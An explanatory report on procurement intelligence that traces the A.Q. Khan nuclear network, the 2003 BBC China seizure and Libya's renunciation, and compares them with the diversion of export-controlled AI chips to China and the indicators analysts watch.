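# Procurement-network intelligence from the A.Q. Khan network to AI chip diversion

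## What procurement intelligence is and what it looks for

Procurement intelligence is the collection and analysis of evidence on what a state or company buys covertly, from whom, by what route and with what money. Analysts use it to work out what a rival has acquired but not declared, and to infer the existence or size of a hidden programme.

The classic case of procurement intelligence concerns the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), Daniel Salisbury's commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, describes how Khan built a purchasing network for Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, then used it to sell nuclear technology for profit to Iran, North Korea and finally Libya. Western intelligence services already had informers inside the network when US and Italian authorities took a consignment bound for Libya off a ship, the BBC China,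 in October 2003. Since the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, prosecutors, journalists and researchers have used similar methods to trace the chips that still reach China.

Foreign purchases are informative because they involve people the buying state does not control. A state can put an enrichment plant underground and keep its own staff quiet, but the people it deals with abroad keep order books, file customs papers and answer to their own banks and courts.

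### A covert supply chain and the traces it leaves

The chain begins with the real buyer, perhaps a weapons laboratory or an AI company, which has money and a list of requirements but cannot order openly. The list can leak through a drawing, a specification or the same unusual enquiry sent to several suppliers. The buyer turns to a broker who knows the trade. Analysts can trace brokers through their messages, travel, commissions, former employers and earlier customers. Some of Khan's brokers and suppliers came from the private firms that Pakistan's programme had relied on since the 1970s.

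Investigators also look for front companies, which pose as ordinary businesses and place orders in their own names to hide the real buyer. A front company has to exist on paper, so investigators can compare its registration date, address and directors with what it is buying. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a review of recent US cases by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives two examples. Prosecutors allege that four people bought controlled AI chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry. They also allege that two Chinese nationals exported chips through ALX Solutions, a California company founded 20 days after those chips began to need a licence.

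The front company orders from a manufacturer or distributor, which may be deceived or complicit. Either way, the seller has an invoice, serial numbers and usually a statement from the customer about who will use the goods and where. For Libya, Khan's network also took over a factory in Malaysia, which machined many of the centrifuge parts. This avoided some suspicious sellers, but the factory still had to buy materials and machine tools and hire staff, and somebody could notice each purchase or hire.

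The goods travel from the seller to a transshipment hub, an intermediate port or country where they change carrier or paperwork before going on. Khan used Dubai, and repackaged goods in loosely regulated free trade zones. Prosecutors say that the hubs in the ALX case were Singapore and Malaysia, and that the export papers named freight forwarders, which normally arrange transport, as the final recipients. Each leg of the journey has its own shipping documents, and an investigator who obtains both sets may find that the same crates arrived at the hub under one description and left under another.

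Relabelling often happens at the hub, but not always. In Operation Gatekeeper, a case the US Department of Justice announced in December 2025, the alleged smugglers did it in American warehouses, covering the chip maker's logo with an invented brand and describing the goods as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". The shipment's weight, value or insurance cover may then not match the label, and warehouse workers will have seen the relabelling.

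Diversion means sending goods to a user or country other than the one declared to the seller or licensing authority. Delivery completes the diversion and leaves the goods missing from the declared destination. US officials look for missing goods through end-use checks, such as the one ALX failed in Singapore. These checks are visits or enquiries to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be.

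Money moves along the chain in the opposite direction from the goods, and the payer is often harder to disguise than the consignee. According to Morrison Foerster, ALX received about $1 million from a company in China and further sums from other firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, while the listed end users were elsewhere. One Gatekeeper defendant, who has pleaded guilty, received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.

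Real chains skip steps or combine several in one firm. Most of these traces also have innocent explanations, since honest distributors use forwarders too, and re-exporting is a major legitimate business in Dubai and Singapore. The evidence becomes strong when records that different people kept for different reasons disagree, as when a property company buys servers, a Thai customer's order is paid for from China, and nobody in Thailand has the servers. The published cases are also a biased sample, because they include only the schemes that investigators recognised, and a more careful smuggler may leave a different pattern.

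### Centrifuges and AI chips

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapon designers generally want about 90 per cent. The two forms are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by their difference in mass, which is about one per cent. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed inside a tall cylinder. The heavier molecules collect near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235.

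Each centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly and processes little gas. Engineers therefore link centrifuges into a cascade, with successive stages to raise the enrichment and many machines side by side in each stage to raise the output. This is why a plant needs thousands of them. The plant that Khan sold to Libya was to have 10,000 centrifuges. According to RUSI, he had to buy or machine around a million parts for it, or about a hundred per centrifuge. A buyer can explain away one precision component more easily than ten thousand identical ones, so much of procurement intelligence on enrichment consists of noticing large quantities.

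An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the huge number of parallel multiplications needed to train and run AI models. A company such as Nvidia or AMD designs the chip but doesn't manufacture it. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints the circuit on silicon, and the foundry or a contractor then packages the chip with fast memory and tests it. Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus mount the chips in servers, commonly eight to each. The servers then go to distributors or directly to the company that runs the data centre.

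The chips get harder to trace as they move along this path. The designer and the foundry know how many they made, and a server maker knows its direct customer, but after two resales perhaps nobody in the legitimate trade knows who has the machine. A diverted AI server is also a finished product, so its buyer needs electricity, cooling and networking but doesn't need to know how to make a chip. A crate of centrifuge parts still needs skilled assembly.

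Chips differ widely in speed, so a plain count misleads. Analysts often convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), after Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research organisation that tracks computing power, makes the conversion by the number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, "dense" meaning that the figure leaves out a speed-up available when many of the numbers are zero. For a mixed stock of chips,

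H100e = Σ (number of chips of type *i*) × (speed of type *i* ÷ speed of an H100).

The 400 older A100 chips in the Janford case come to 126 H100e. In a much larger case, US prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees diverted servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI estimated that those servers held roughly 80,000 chips, about half of them newer B200s, for a total of about 141,000 H100e.

The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model can answer users, so the H20 is much more useful for that work than its score indicates.

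### What the export controls cover

Export controls determine which purchases a buyer needs to conceal. For nuclear goods, the common reference is two lists maintained by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body of nearly fifty exporting states formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. One list covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as complete centrifuges. The other covers dual-use goods, such as certain high-strength metals and machine tools, which have both commercial and weapons uses. Each member applies the lists, which are not a treaty, through its own licensing law. Khan's early buyers benefited from differences between countries' laws.

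AI chips have no comparable multilateral list. The controls that matter are American, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They apply to chips made in Taiwan because US law also covers certain foreign products made with American technology.

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for chips sold to China that exceeded set levels of both processing speed and chip-to-chip communication speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing speed but reduced the communication speed. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that BIS concluded China could still buy chips that trained models almost as well as the best available. To close that gap, BIS's October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, dropped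 the communication test and relied on total processing performance (TPP, operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved) and performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new thresholds.

The US has since both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, which the Trump administration declined to enforce from May. In April 2025 the US began requiring a licence for the H20. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. The US lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

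The H200 is a successor to the H100 with more and faster memory. Until the end of 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell it to China with a presumption of denial. In December, President Trump announced that sales could go ahead in return for a 25 per cent payment. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the government collects this payment as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, allows case-by-case approval for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A product's sales to China may not exceed half of its US sales, and an independent US laboratory must test each shipment,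 though it may test only a sample.

Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200 chips to China (*US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). Reuters reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August (*Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Bloomberg reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them (*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

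The latest change concerns chips that never enter China. It has generally been lawful for Chinese companies to rent computing power in foreign data centres. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. The rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips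 abroad*. Sales there to qualifying US-headquartered companies are exempt.

The date of a shipment matters as much as its contents. An H20 could lawfully enter China without a licence in March 2025 but not that May. An H200 in a Chinese data centre no longer proves smuggling, but a lawful one should have a licence, an American customs entry and a laboratory report, so investigators can treat missing records as a lead.

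### Enforcement, warning and verification

People put procurement evidence to three uses that are easy to confuse, because the same invoice may serve all of them.

To enforce its export law, a government must prove that particular people knowingly sent particular goods without a licence, but it needn't account for every shipment. Epoch AI notes that the Supermicro indictment explicitly places in China only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers at issue. That may be enough for a conviction, but it doesn't establish how much China received. The number of cases doesn't measure the amount of smuggling either. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 per cent for fiscal 2026, and more investigators will find more cases even if smuggling stays level.

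Analysts who use procurement intelligence to warn of a hidden programme try to work out whether it exists and how far it has got. The purchases they examine may be legal, and a few odd orders and one well-placed informer can justify a closer look even if that evidence would not satisfy a court. For this purpose, speed matters more than completeness, and intelligence services may let a shipment pass if stopping it would expose their source.

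Verifying an agreement is the most demanding of the three. An inspector has to determine whether a party's total holdings, including any purchases nobody found, stay within a limit, and has to support that conclusion with evidence other governments can examine. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled to China through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. A prosecutor can work with that uncertainty, and even the lower figure is alarming enough to justify a warning. But if an agreed limit fell within that range, the estimate could not show whether China had complied.

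Nuclear inspectors have a declaration to test. Libya and Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, so undeclared enrichment was itself a breach. By contrast, no international compute limit (an agreed ceiling on how much AI computing power a party may own or use) is in force. The American rules are one country's restrictions on its own trade. China has not agreed to report its chips to anyone, and a dealer who resells export-controlled chips there breaks no Chinese law.

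## How the Khan network was penetrated and exposed

### From buying to selling

Pakistan began buying nuclear equipment in secret after India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. It built an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, and relied on Khan to equip it. Khan knew the centrifuge designs from working in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. He bought parts through European engineers and traders, some of whom he had met during his time there.

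Much of what is public about these people comes from Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), whose officers questioned B.S.A. Tahir, Khan's associate in Dubai. Their account needs careful handling because Tahir was describing his own conduct to investigators. The police also had an interest, and argued at length that Malaysia had broken no rules and that most of those involved were European. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later checked parts of the story against shipping papers, laboratory samples and interviews with other members of the network, so its account deserves more weight where the two differ.

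Khan was offering centrifuge technology for sale by 1984, while his suppliers were still equipping Pakistan. Heinz Mebus, a German engineer who has since died, allegedly took part in talks around 1984 or 1985 about supplying centrifuge designs to Iran. Tahir said Khan asked him in 1994 or 1995 to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. He said he moved them through Dubai on an Iranian company's merchant ship, and that the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash.

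The same Europeans often supplied both Pakistan and Khan's customers, which must have made it hard for outsiders to see that he had begun selling. A shipment of valves from Switzerland to Dubai could have been for Pakistan, as in earlier years, or for one of those customers.

The public evidence on North Korea is much thinner. Bush (2004), in *Remarks at the National Defense University*, said that Khan and his associates supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with designs for older and more advanced centrifuges, components, and "in some cases" complete machines. He gave no dates, quantities or routes for the North Korean sales.

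### Libya's order

According to Tahir, the dealings with Libya began in 1997, when he and Khan met two Libyans in Istanbul who asked Khan to supply centrifuges. One was Mohamad Matuq Mohamad, who headed the Libyan side in later meetings, and Tahir knew the other only as Karim. More meetings followed in Casablanca and Dubai until about 2002.

Khan had been trying to sell to Libya for thirteen years by then. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) traces the contact to January 1984, when Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official, who judged that Libya lacked the people and industry to use it. The two sides met again between 1989 and 1991 and agreed a sale. Libya received some drawings and components, but the United Nations embargo of 1992 halted the deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA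 that they had seen this equipment and received some of it.

Libya left these early contacts out of the supposedly complete history it gave inspectors in December 2003. The IAEA learned of them only in early 2007, from members of the network.

Libya returned to Khan in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type, which the IAEA calls the L-1, and most of the components for another 200. In September 2000 it received two L-2s, a more advanced model with a rotor made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. Libya then ordered 5,000 L-2s, at least three years after the Istanbul meeting that opened the sale, and later raised the order to 10,000. It also ordered the piping, vacuum equipment, drive systems and feed stations for a complete plant.

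The network also supplied about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, although the parties had discussed twenty. IAEA samples showed that the material was natural and depleted uranium, but the Malaysian police described it as enriched. By 2008 the agency had established how it reached Libya but not where it came from. In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also supplied documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon.

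The IAEA used two phrases to grade its confidence in Libya's statements. It called a statement "consistent" with its findings when the statement agreed with everything the agency knew. It used "not inconsistent" when it had too little information to confirm a statement but no credible information against it. The agency called Libya's account of the L-2 order "consistent" after inspectors had examined the equipment and the payment and shipping documents, but it called the account of the 1989–91 dealings only "not inconsistent".

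### The suppliers and the Malaysian factory

Khan's associates subcontracted the L-2 order to firms in many countries. The IAEA listed thirteen countries that the network used, including Germany, Japan, Liechtenstein, South Africa and South Korea. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, coordinated much of the work. He had taken over his family's Dubai company, SMB, in 1985 and met Khan while selling air conditioners to Khan's laboratory in Pakistan. The police report describes the roles that Tahir and others allegedly played in supplying Libya.

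| Person | Base | Alleged part in the Libyan order |
|---|---|---|
| B.S.A. Tahir | Dubai | Ordered components and arranged their transshipment |
| Peter Griffin | France, with business in Dubai | Planned a machine shop in Libya and supplied a lathe and a furnace |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Prepared some components, including valves, and obtained others from European firms |
| Urs Tinner, his son | Malaysia | Set up and oversaw production at the SCOPE factory |
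| Gotthard Lerch | Switzerland | Tried to buy pipes for the machine shop in South Africa, without success |
| Gunas Jireh | Turkey | Supplied aluminium castings and a dynamo |
| Selim Alguadis | Turkey | Supplied electrical cabinets and voltage regulators |

Officials have disagreed about how organised the network was. Bush described it in corporate terms, calling Khan its "director" and Tahir its "chief financial officer and money launderer". The Malaysian police described a loose network with no rigid hierarchy. The IAEA's findings fall between the two. It found that the centrifuge know-how came from a single source, while intermediaries arranged the manufacturing and delivery.

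Tahir first planned to make the aluminium parts in Turkey with Jireh. In 2001 he instead took the work to a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), and presented it as an order for the oil and gas industry. SCOPE was a subsidiary of a petroleum services group and had a factory at Shah Alam with about 30 permanent staff. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit.

Urs Tinner joined SCOPE as a full-time technical consultant in April 2002, on Tahir's recommendation. He brought in machine tools through his father and a Swiss company owned by his brother Marco. He also recommended buying 300 tonnes of aluminium tube and bar from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. The grades he chose were not subject to export controls, so the purchase raised no suspicion at SCOPE.

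Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai. The police also found a packing list dated August 2002 for a consignment to a different Dubai firm, so there may have been more than four. They found no document recording an export from SCOPE to Libya. Seen from Malaysia alone, the trade looked like an ordinary manufacturer selling metal parts to a customer in the Gulf.

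The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making, and several facts support this. SCOPE made only stationary parts, such as casings and flanges, and not the more distinctive-looking rotating ones. When the police showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear specialists, the specialists could not say with confidence that the parts were for centrifuges. Staff recalled that Urs Tinner took back each drawing once the component was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and that he erased the technical drawings from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took his personnel file and the hard disk he had used. But the police were Malaysian officials investigating a Malaysian company when the country's reputation was at stake, so their conclusion is better treated as plausible than as proved.

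SCOPE's importance to the network is also uncertain. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, called its factory one of the network's largest in a speech that VOA reported. The Malaysian police replied that he was exaggerating because the factory had filled only one order and could not have built a whole centrifuge.

### How American and British intelligence got inside

*Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017), published in the CIA's journal, gives the fullest public account of the intelligence work and the diplomacy around it. The CIA worked against Khan throughout Tenet's seven years as director. Its early information was fragmentary, mostly circumstantial, and not enough to act on. Tenet guarded the operation so closely that he often briefed only the president.

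The commission that Bush appointed to review American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction gave another official account in its *Case Study* of Libya (WMD Commission, 2005). By 2000, according to the commission, American intelligence agencies had information that Khan's network was shipping centrifuge technology to Libya. They later learned that the network had also supplied Libya's nuclear weapon design. Inspections after 2003 confirmed that the agencies had a fairly accurate picture of Libya's equipment, although they overestimated what Libya could do with it.

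Officials have described their methods only in general terms. Bush said that American and British officers followed the network's transactions, monitored Khan's travel, shadowed his associates, recorded their conversations and "penetrated their operations". Tenet also said that spies got inside the network over several years, but neither man named an informer.

Urs Tinner may have been a CIA informer. Kerr (2006), an arms control analyst, summarised a report by the journalist Ron Suskind that the CIA had recruited Tinner and that he told the agency about the shipment to Libya. That would help explain how the intelligence services could follow parts from one small factory in Malaysia to Dubai and then onto a particular ship. It also makes Tinner's departure from SCOPE harder to interpret. The police thought he had removed his files to hide his tracks and keep the drawings from the staff, but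 an informer might have removed them to preserve evidence or protect himself.

But the recorded conversations suggest other kinds of access besides a single informer at the factory, as do documents that Tenet later said the CIA had stolen from Khan.

The details remain classified, and the WMD Commission wrote that it could not discuss how the agencies traced the weapon design to Khan or how they detected the ship and its cargo, beyond crediting "a variety of innovative collection efforts". It also did not disclose some of the surprises in Libya's later declarations. Outsiders know that the penetration succeeded but cannot judge which methods mattered most, or how many earlier shipments the agencies watched and let pass. Critics have since argued that the CIA waited too long to act.

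### March to December 2003

Libya made its approach before anyone stopped the ship. As the invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003, a senior British intelligence officer flew to Washington to report that Saif al-Islam Qadhafi, a son of the Libyan leader, and Musa Kusa, the head of Libya's external intelligence service, wanted to "clear the air" about unconventional weapons. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, agreed to test the offer through intelligence channels, and the CIA gave the task to Steve Kappes, one of the top two officers in its clandestine service.

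Kappes and a British colleague met the Libyans in Europe in April, May and August. At the first meeting, Kusa admitted that Libya had broken almost every arms control treaty it had signed, and suggested that it would give up its secret programmes. But the Libyans wanted concessions first and would not agree to verification. Muammar Qadhafi met Kappes in Libya in early September. He said he wanted to "clean the file", but grew angry at the mention of inspections. He then conceded that "visits" by technical experts might be acceptable, but the two sides made no firm arrangements.

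By then the intelligence services knew that centrifuge parts were on their way to Libya. Seizing them would warn Khan, so Bush and Tenet first tried to turn Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, against him. In New York on 24 September, Bush asked Musharraf to see Tenet the next day. At that meeting, Tenet told Musharraf that Khan was betraying his country and showed him Pakistani centrifuge blueprints and drawings that should have been in a vault in Islamabad. Tenet presented Khan's actions as the theft of Pakistan's secrets because Khan was a national hero, and a charge of treason would carry more weight in Pakistan than a charge of proliferation. Musharraf replied that he would take care of it.

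American and British officers had followed the parts from Malaysia to Dubai and watched them go aboard the BBC China, a German-owned ship. After it passed through the Suez Canal, the German and Italian authorities had it brought to Taranto, in southern Italy. Tobey dates the ship's arrival to 3 October, and the Malaysian police date the search to 4 October. The authorities removed five 40-foot containers that the ship's manifest listed as "used machine parts". The containers held thousands of centrifuge components in wooden boxes that still carried SCOPE's logo.

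Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, took further evidence about Khan to Musharraf on 6 October. The next day, a British intelligence officer told the Libyans about the seizure and presented evidence that they still had an enrichment programme. The Libyans answered that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. This was partly believable, because the order did predate Libya's first approach in March 2003. But SCOPE's last shipment to Dubai left five months later, in August, and nobody had cancelled it.

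Libya now accepted a visit by American and British experts from 19 to 29 October. The officials who met them did not seem to know who the visitors were, and some apparently feared that Qadhafi was testing their loyalty. The experts extracted small concessions by packing their bags and threatening to leave. They went home convinced that the Libyans were still holding back, especially about the nuclear programme.

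CIA and MI6 officers met the head of the Malaysian police's Special Branch on 10 November, told him about the seized boxes and asked for help investigating Tahir. In late November Kappes and his British colleague confronted Libya with more evidence.

On the second technical visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans acknowledged that they had a nuclear weapons programme and had bought uranium hexafluoride. They also disclosed 25 tons of mustard agent and the weapon design documents from Khan.

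The remaining argument was over what Qadhafi would say in public. In London on 16 December the Libyans produced a draft statement that mentioned no banned weapons. After six hours they agreed to name each category. Blair telephoned Qadhafi on 18 December and pressed for a clear declaration, and the two governments rejected two more Libyan drafts that evening. On 19 December Libya's foreign minister announced that the country would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and Qadhafi endorsed the statement in writing.

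American aircraft removed the uranium hexafluoride and the most sensitive centrifuge parts in January 2004, and a ship collected the bulkier equipment in March. Khan had confessed by 11 February, when Bush described the network in public.

### What reached Libya anyway

The seizure stopped only part of the order. L-2 components had been arriving in Libya in large quantities since December 2002, ten months before the search at Taranto. IAEA inspectors found them in January 2004, still boxed. The public record doesn't show whether Western intelligence missed these earlier deliveries or saw them and chose to wait.

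Tahir told the Malaysian police that the authorities also missed Jireh's aluminium castings and dynamo, which were on the BBC China itself and continued to the Libyan machine shop. He said that two weeks after the seizure he sent Alguadis's electrical cabinets and voltage regulators to Libya through Dubai, and that they arrived without difficulty. If that is true, Tahir was still using Dubai as a transshipment hub after the network had lost a cargo that passed through it.

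These two claims rest on Tahir's word. The police repeated them partly to suggest that Western governments had acted selectively, seizing boxes marked with a Malaysian company's name while Turkish goods went through. The authorities may instead have been looking for particular containers that an informer or surveillance team had identified. Castings and a dynamo are ordinary industrial goods, so a searcher without a specific tip would have had little reason to stop them.

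The IAEA confirmed a more serious miss in a footnote to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (GOV/2004/33, 28 May 2004). One container of L-2 components had "escaped the attention" of the authorities who seized the BBC China, and it reached Libya in March 2004. Press accounts have differed about where the container came from. Arms Control Today cited IAEA officials who placed it aboard the same ship, which fits the footnote's wording, but the IAEA did not explain where it had been in the five months between the seizure and its arrival. Inspectors learned of the container because Libya reported it, and they might never have done so if Libya had still been hiding its programme.

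Other parts of the order never turned up in Libya. The IAEA's next report, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (August 2004), mentions a missing consignment of equipment for handling uranium hexafluoride. Libyan engineers had also studied a full set of supporting equipment for the 10,000 centrifuges in another African country. The supplier apparently held this equipment back when Libya changed course.

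Libya also had not received any rotating parts for the 10,000 machines, which are the hardest parts to make. It may have planned to produce some of them itself. Tahir said the machine shop was meant to make components that Libya could not obtain abroad. The equipment removed in March 2004 included 38 tons of maraging steel, as well as flow-forming machines, which can shape metal into thin-walled tubes.

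### Whether the seizure changed Libya's decision

American officials gave the seizure much of the credit for Libya's renunciation. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, said in September 2004 that it had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role". The WMD Commission, more cautiously, called the intelligence operations that led to the seizure "a critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programmes to outside scrutiny.

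Libya started talking more than six months before the seizure, so the seizure cannot explain why it did. Kappes thought Libya's leaders wanted foreign investment for a decrepit oil industry, Western education for their people and an end to their isolation. He also thought the speed of the American victory in Afghanistan had impressed them. The WMD Commission added that slow progress on the bomb may have made the effort easier to give up. Several years earlier, some American analysts had identified renunciation as a natural next step for Qadhafi.

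The evidence that the seizure mattered is stronger on verification, which Libya had resisted at every meeting from April to September. Foreign experts were in the country twelve days after the British officer presented the evidence. This timing doesn't prove that the seizure changed Qadhafi's mind, since he had already said that "visits" might be acceptable and might have allowed one eventually. But without the seizure, he would have had less reason to hurry and could have tried to show the visitors an incomplete programme.

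The Libyans seem to have disclosed roughly what they thought the Americans and British could already prove. They held back in October, faced new evidence in November and admitted far more in December. They never declared several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, which the Americans and British had not discovered. The new government found them after Qadhafi's fall in 2011.

Saddam Hussein's capture, another popular explanation for the renunciation, cannot account for what the Libyans revealed during the second technical visit, because it happened on 13 December, the day after the visit ended. Robert Joseph, the White House official at the London talks three days after the capture, sensed that it weighed on the Libyans, and it may have affected their willingness to make a public statement.

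The two governments' handling of the seizure may have mattered as much as the evidence it gave them. In a rare piece of testimony from the Libyan side, Saif Qadhafi later said that their discretion persuaded his father that the Americans did not intend to humiliate him. Tobey relied heavily on Tenet's memoir and on interviews with former American, British and IAEA officials, several of whom had taken part in the negotiations and had reason to think their own work decisive.

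On this evidence, the seizure probably made it much harder for Libya to improve its relations with a partial confession. The evidence does not show that Libya would otherwise have kept its nuclear programme.

### Whether the Proliferation Security Initiative made it possible

Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003. Its members agree to use their existing legal powers to stop shipments related to weapons of mass destruction, and to practise doing so together. It has no formal structure and gives members no new right to search ships. Germany and Italy were early members, so officials soon presented the interception of the BBC China as the initiative's first great success. In February 2004 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said PSI had "already proven its worth" by stopping the cargo.

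Later accounts from officials undercut that claim. For *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, Boese interviewed John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time. Wolf said the operation was "separate" from PSI and grew out of the earlier effort to track Khan. A foreign official familiar with the operation told Boese that it was in the spirit of PSI but "not a PSI operation". On 27 May 2005 Rice, by then secretary of state, mistakenly said that the cargo came from North Korea, which suggests some officials were repeating the story without knowing the details. Four days later she described PSI only as the "framework for action" behind the seizure. Joseph was still citing the ship as a PSI success in July 2006, according to Arms Control Today.

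The two CIA men closest to the events also disagree about PSI's role. Tenet wrote in his memoir that the seizure had "almost nothing to do with that program". Kappes said PSI was "the reason they were able to put that ship into harbor". They may have had different stages in mind. PSI had no part in finding the cargo, which took years of work against Khan's network that began long before the initiative existed. But getting the ship into port required quick cooperation from Germany, where the owners were, and from Italy, where the search would take place.

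Tobey argues that PSI almost certainly made this cooperation easier, and that the governments would almost certainly have stopped the ship without it. He notes that in earlier cases American officials had tracked illicit goods but could not arrange a seizure before delivery. Commitments and contacts arranged in advance could plausibly save time. But Germany had stopped suspicious shipments before PSI existed, and no official who credits PSI has identified a step at Taranto that Germany and Italy could not have taken without it.

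## Choosing which goods to watch

The officers who searched the BBC China knew which containers they wanted, but most analysts start with less information. A hidden programme buys thousands of different products, and analysts have to decide which ones to look for in order books and on customs forms.

### Five tests for an indicator

The IAEA keeps a reference work for this purpose, the Physical Model, which describes each step in making nuclear material and the equipment, materials and other signs that go with it. *The IAEA's Physical Model* (Boyer, Disser and colleagues, 2018) explains that the agency rates each sign as strong, medium or weak according to how specific it is to one process. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) proposes also rating how necessary each item is. Its example is the centrifuge rotor, which can be made from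 either maraging steel or carbon fibre, so neither material is essential.

A good worth watching has few makers, so an analyst can hope to ask all of them about their customers. When there are hundreds, a buyer refused by one seller tries another. The good should also have few innocent uses, or nearly every sale that matches the watch list will be legitimate. The programme should need it in bulk, because the total bought then hints at the plant's size. The good should also be hard to replace, or the buyer will switch to a substitute once somebody starts watching.

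Finally, someone must be able to count the good being watched. DFAT's *Advisory Note*, an Australian government guide for exporters, matches centrifuges and their parts to customs codes that include 8421. That heading also covers spin dryers and filters, so analysts can learn little about enrichment from its totals.

The effect of innocent uses can be put as a formula:

odds after an order = odds before it × (chance that a covert programme buys the good ÷ chance that an ordinary customer does).

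Suppose, using invented numbers, that one customer in 10,000 is a front for an enrichment programme, and that a front is 30 times more likely than other customers to order a certain alloy. An order for the alloy raises the probability that the customer is a front to only 0.3 per cent. If the customer also orders a machine tool and a vacuum part, and each is equally strong evidence, the probability rises to about 8 per cent with the first and 73 per cent with both. This assumes that ordinary customers buy the three goods independently. An aerospace workshop may want all three, so a real combination is usually weaker evidence.

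Iraq's orders for a centrifuge factory at Al Furat formed such a combination. According to exportcontrols.info's *Table List of Key Contracts or Orders*, Iraq ordered a computer-controlled machine tool from one company in November 1988. Within four days in January 1989, it ordered aluminium alloy tubes, a flow-forming machine and a lathe for trimming cylinders from three other companies. A supplier who saw only one of these orders had much less information than an analyst who could see all four.

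### How centrifuge goods score

Maraging steel does well on most of the tests. Few mills make it, and its ordinary customers are mainly aerospace firms and toolmakers. US nuclear export rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, cover rotor parts made of maraging steel that can reach a tensile strength of 1.95 gigapascals. But rotors and bellows, the flexible joints between rotor sections, can also be made of carbon fibre or aluminium, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*, so a programme that stops buying the steel may only have changed its centrifuge design.

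A finished rotor is stronger evidence of a centrifuge programme than any material. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2014), by the UN group that monitored sanctions on Iran, includes an annotated photograph of Iranian centrifuges. Rotor sections for the basic model, the IR-1, are about 100 millimetres across and 40 centimetres long, with a wall one millimetre thick. Hardly anyone else wants thousands of such tubes. But analysts seldom see rotors in trade, because programmes prefer to make their own. The panel judged that Iran imported the alloy or fibre and made the rotors itself. Analysts therefore have to watch the materials and the production machines, such as the filament winders that wrap carbon fibre into tubes.

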